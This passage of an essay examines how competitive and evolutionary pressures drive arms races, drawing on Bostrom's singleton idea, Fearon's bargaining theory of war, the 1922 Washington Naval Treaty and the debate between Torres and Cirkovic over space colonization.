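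Bostrom prefers to change what society rewards, using taxes and subsidies more than bans. In the earlier case, people who enjoy life start with half of all wealth, but their wealth grows by 1 per cent a year while that of single-minded workers grows by 2 per cent. With no policy, total wealth grows about fivefold in a century, but the first group's share falls to 27 per cent. If a ban on single-minded work holds everyone to 1 per cent, shares stay equal but total wealth grows only 2.7-fold. If the government instead takes half a per cent of the workers' wealth each year and gives it to the others, both groups' wealth grows by 1.5 per cent a year, so their shares stay equal and total wealth grows 4.4-fold.

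Private generosity probably wouldn't stop the process. A million people might all want enjoyable lives to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

A single country could adopt the tax, but it would then grow by 1.5 per cent a year while a country made up only of single-minded workers grew by 2 per cent. Over 500 years, the second country's size relative to the first would increase nearly twelvefold. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, because competition between countries would otherwise undo whatever each did at home.

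This conclusion rules out less than it seems to, because Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a self-enforcing moral code, as a possible singleton. Assadi's strong coordination might qualify if it were firm enough. A country that nobody could invade would be a more genuine exception. It could keep its tax for as long as it liked, although its share of the world's wealth would shrink.

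A world government could become a permanent tyranny. Bostrom writes that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". Its people would have no neighbouring countries to rescue or inspire them. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that such a regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it more stable. Surveillance and control over people's minds could prevent a revolt indefinitely.

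If a campaign raised the chance of a world government from 30 to 40 per cent, the chance that every escape fails in the earlier example would fall from 21 to 18 per cent. But if more than three in ten world governments became permanent tyrannies, the campaign would increase the risk of tyranny by more than it reduced the risk of an evolutionary future. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination among several powers may be more promising.

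### Why rivals fail to make a bargain

People often manage a shared resource without a government forcing them to. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for the places, and each boat moved to the next place every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. Assadi takes this example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, which was fairly easy because anyone whose place had been taken would notice at once.

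Rival states should also want to agree, since fighting harms both. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states that dispute $100. If either starts a war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both would prefer any split that gave each more than $30. Such bargains always exist if states can divide what they are disputing and don't enjoy gambling. The absence of a world government therefore doesn't explain war without an account of what stops states from finding a bargain or keeping it.

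One obstacle is private information. If each state has secret reasons to feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could try to compare strengths, but each would gain by exaggerating, and a state that honestly described its plans might help the other side defeat it.

The other main obstacle is commitment. Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year. State A has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now, but a new weapon will raise this to 80 per cent next year. The winner would take all the income from then on, war costs each side 200, and both value each year's income at nine tenths of the previous year's. If B attacks now, it can expect 500, which is 70 per cent of an income stream worth 1,000, minus the 200 cost of war. If it waits, A can demand everything from next year, because B would then expect to gain nothing from war. Waiting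 therefore gives B at most this year's income of 100, so it attacks.

Both states would prefer a permanent agreement that gave B 60 a year and A 40. This would be worth 600 to B and 400 to A, whereas A can expect only 100 from a war now. But A can't bind itself to accept 40 once it is strong enough to take more. In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack because of the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear invasion and understands its rival's intentions perfectly. A new technology that is about to change the balance of power can create this problem.

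Agreement is even harder when attack has the advantage, as Jervis also argued. In the dispute over $100, if the side that strikes first wins 80 per cent of the time, each state needs at least $60 to leave the other alone, but they have only $100 to share.

Technology might help with both obstacles. Assadi mentions reliable lie detectors, cryptography that proves one fact without revealing others, and machines that rivals build together to enforce a treaty. States could also leave deposits that they would lose if they were caught cheating. If cheating gains a state 50 and others detect it half the time, a deposit of more than 100 makes honesty the better choice, as long as everyone trusts whoever holds the money.

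But clever engineers can also defeat such safeguards. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest to expert judges but secretly cheated. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its weapons.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

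After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued their large wartime naval programmes, and Britain felt obliged to keep up. In 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the main naval powers to a conference in Washington. When it opened that November, he proposed that they stop building capital ships for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan would keep their fleets in a ratio of 10:10:6. France and Italy joined partly because Britain did not want to be the only European power bound by such limits (1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021)).

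The treaty of February 1922, which Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) reproduces, set these limits on total tonnage:

| | Capital ships, after replacements | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **British Empire** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| **France** | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 60,000 |

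The *Washington Naval Treaty* limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also required the three largest navies to give up 70 capital ships, some only planned: 30 American, 23 British and 17 Japanese. The navies had to sink the surplus ships, break them up or turn them into targets. They had six months to make most of them unfit for battle and another year to finish disposing of them.

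Britain and Germany had failed to agree on a ratio before 1914, and the United States and Japan also wanted different ratios. Japan's navy calculated that it needed at least 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had reached much the same conclusion, so they insisted on 60 per cent. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60 per cent in return for a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, which would make it harder for an American fleet to operate near Japan. The two countries reached a bargain by adding a second issue, as Fearon would expect.

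Each country had other reasons to settle. Britain expected to come third if the race continued, so equality with the United States was an improvement. Kato overruled angry naval officers because he thought Japan needed sound finances and good relations with Washington. The Americans also got around the problem of private information, because their codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew that Japan would settle for 60 per cent if it had to.

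The treaty largely stopped the building of capital ships for about 14 years, but navies competed in building other ships instead. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but each navy could have as many cruisers as it liked, and navies soon began building them up to these limits. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this competition. The London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies. It also extended the halt on most new capital ships through 1936, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows.

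The 1922 treaty restrained battleships but also gave navies a reason to experiment with their successor, the aircraft carrier, by letting them convert some unfinished capital ships. Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, both of which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. By then carriers were beginning to replace battleships as the most important warships.

Japanese officers who resented the ratio challenged it openly from 1930. Their influence grew, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The treaty ended two years later, and Japan then secretly built battleships nearly twice as heavy as the old limit. The treaty did not solve the commitment problem, because members could leave when their aims or prospects changed. It lasted as long as it did partly because large warships are hard to hide and take years to build, so a state that complied would have time to respond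 if another cheated. Rivals would have much less protection if they agreed to give up a weapon that one of them could build secretly in a few months.

### Living out of reach

A strong enough defence would make agreements unnecessary, because people could ignore what their rivals did. Assadi suggests that foragers on remote islands, such as the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, once had such a defence. Farmers displaced foragers from most of the good farmland on the continents, but for thousands of years couldn't easily reach these islands.

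The protection lasted only until ships improved. Britain established a penal colony in the Andamans in 1858, and disease and violence then killed most of the people on the main islands. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island still live by hunting and gathering, but now largely because India forbids outsiders to land. They could not keep out a modern navy, so they depend on India's restraint. If there is a 5 per cent chance each century that an invention will overcome a given natural barrier, the barrier has a 36 per cent chance of lasting 2,000 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 10,000.

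The expansion of the universe might create a barrier that no invention could overcome. In tens of billions of years, it will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. Settlers could compete until they were safe from rivals and then live as they wished, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. Assadi is unsure whether technology will ultimately favour defence, or whether people would be willing to wait so long.

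In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling space would make people less safe by creating new means of destruction and new reasons for war. For example, a spacecraft able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Torres draws on Deudney's work to make a similar argument about much greater distances in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018).

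Torres expects colonists to develop different bodies, minds and beliefs, until they can hardly understand one another. Each colony would then find it hard to judge whether another's weapons were defensive, which would create a security dilemma. On Earth a government can reduce such fears by punishing attackers, but a government can't police colonies that take decades to reach. A ship flying at a quarter of the speed of light would take more than 80 years to reach Gliese 581, a fairly close star about 20 light years away, and its report of arrival would take another 20 years to return.

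Threats of retaliation might not keep the peace either. With billions of possible attackers, a colony might not know whom to punish, and a powerful enough weapon might leave no survivors to retaliate. Without that deterrent, even a peaceful colony might attack to remove a future danger. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion that the longer people put off settling space, the better.

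The astronomer Milan Cirkovic replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018). He argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in a war between stars, because an attacker would have to send everything it needed across a huge distance. Defenders could also destroy whatever the attacker hoped to steal, and a colony that wanted resources would do better to take one of the galaxy's billions of undefended stars. This is a strong argument against wars of plunder, but Torres also worries about wars started out of fear. A colony that wanted to eliminate a threat would have no reason to care if the defenders destroyed their own resources.

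Cirkovic also expects most of the drives behind human aggression to disappear once minds no longer depend on biology. But a security dilemma needs only minds that want to survive, and Bostrom counts survival as useful for almost any goal. In the same reply, Cirkovic says that a machine devoted to making spaceships would easily defeat one devoted to making paperclips, and would fill the universe with its own values. If so, selection would still shape what minds wanted after they stopped depending on biology.

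Torres's point about distance is more convincing. A message takes minutes or hours to cross the solar system, years or decades to reach nearby stars, and tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy. His argument against government therefore applies best to the galaxy and hardly at all to Mars. The solar system might be small enough to govern, but that would also leave its colonies within reach of the attacks Deudney fears. Colonies around distant stars would be harder to govern and to attack. Even a perfect defence there would protect only what people had already settled, and would not stop the race for empty stars that Hanson describes.

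Cirkovic adds that differences between people will also grow on Earth, where enemies are much closer together. If such differences always led to war, the argument against settling space would justify suppressing them on Earth too. Staying on Earth would also leave the rest of space to any other species that expanded. These objections are stronger against a permanent ban than against waiting until people know how to keep distant colonies at peace, which Bostrom suggests as an option for a singleton.

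### Who drives the race?

Cremer and Kemp think the process may be less powerful than these proposals assume. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope of transforming human beings through technology with a duty to create as much well-being as possible over the very long term. They argue that its supporters treat technological growth as almost unstoppable, and so give too little thought to not building dangerous technologies.

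In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, puts more of the blame on particular people. He argues that early states grew where a few people could seize stored food, control the best weapons and rule subjects who had nowhere else to go. The rulers then competed for status and power at everyone else's expense. He thinks a few governments and companies create most of the worst dangers today. He wants ordinary citizens to have much more control over those governments and companies, for example through citizens' assemblies.

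If he is right, it is misleading to say that nobody chose a particular arms race. Perhaps the landowners of Tarn wanted canals even if the diggers didn't. The Washington conference gives this view some support. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how Senator William Borah led opposition in Congress to the American naval build-up, and how public demand for disarmament helped bring about the talks. But citizens don't always restrain their leaders. In 1909 a public panic pushed the British government to build more battleships. Giving the diggers of Tarn a vote would also do little to protect them if Esk's landowners still commanded an army.

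The belief that nobody can stop a race might help to cause one. In the stag hunt, a state does best to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose two governments each put the chance at 60 per cent, until a persuasive book about the inevitability of arms races lowers it to 40. Both would then arm, and the book's prediction would come true only because they believed it. Officials who think a race is inevitable may also overlook mutual restraint, as the British army did over the Seistan railway.

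Assadi argues that if competition shapes history more than decisions do, we should also doubt that better decisions can stop it.

The best reply is that belief matters much less in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a state gains by arming even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. A government that wrongly denied the pressure might be unprepared for it. The United States could safely give up biological weapons only because it had other ways to deter an attack. The belief also can't explain the oldest cases, since farmers spread across Europe without any theory of technological progress.

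People can also decide to act because they believe a race will continue if nobody does. In 1921 Britain and Japan expected a long and ruinous naval race with the United States, which was richer, and that expectation helped persuade them to sign the Washington Naval Treaty.
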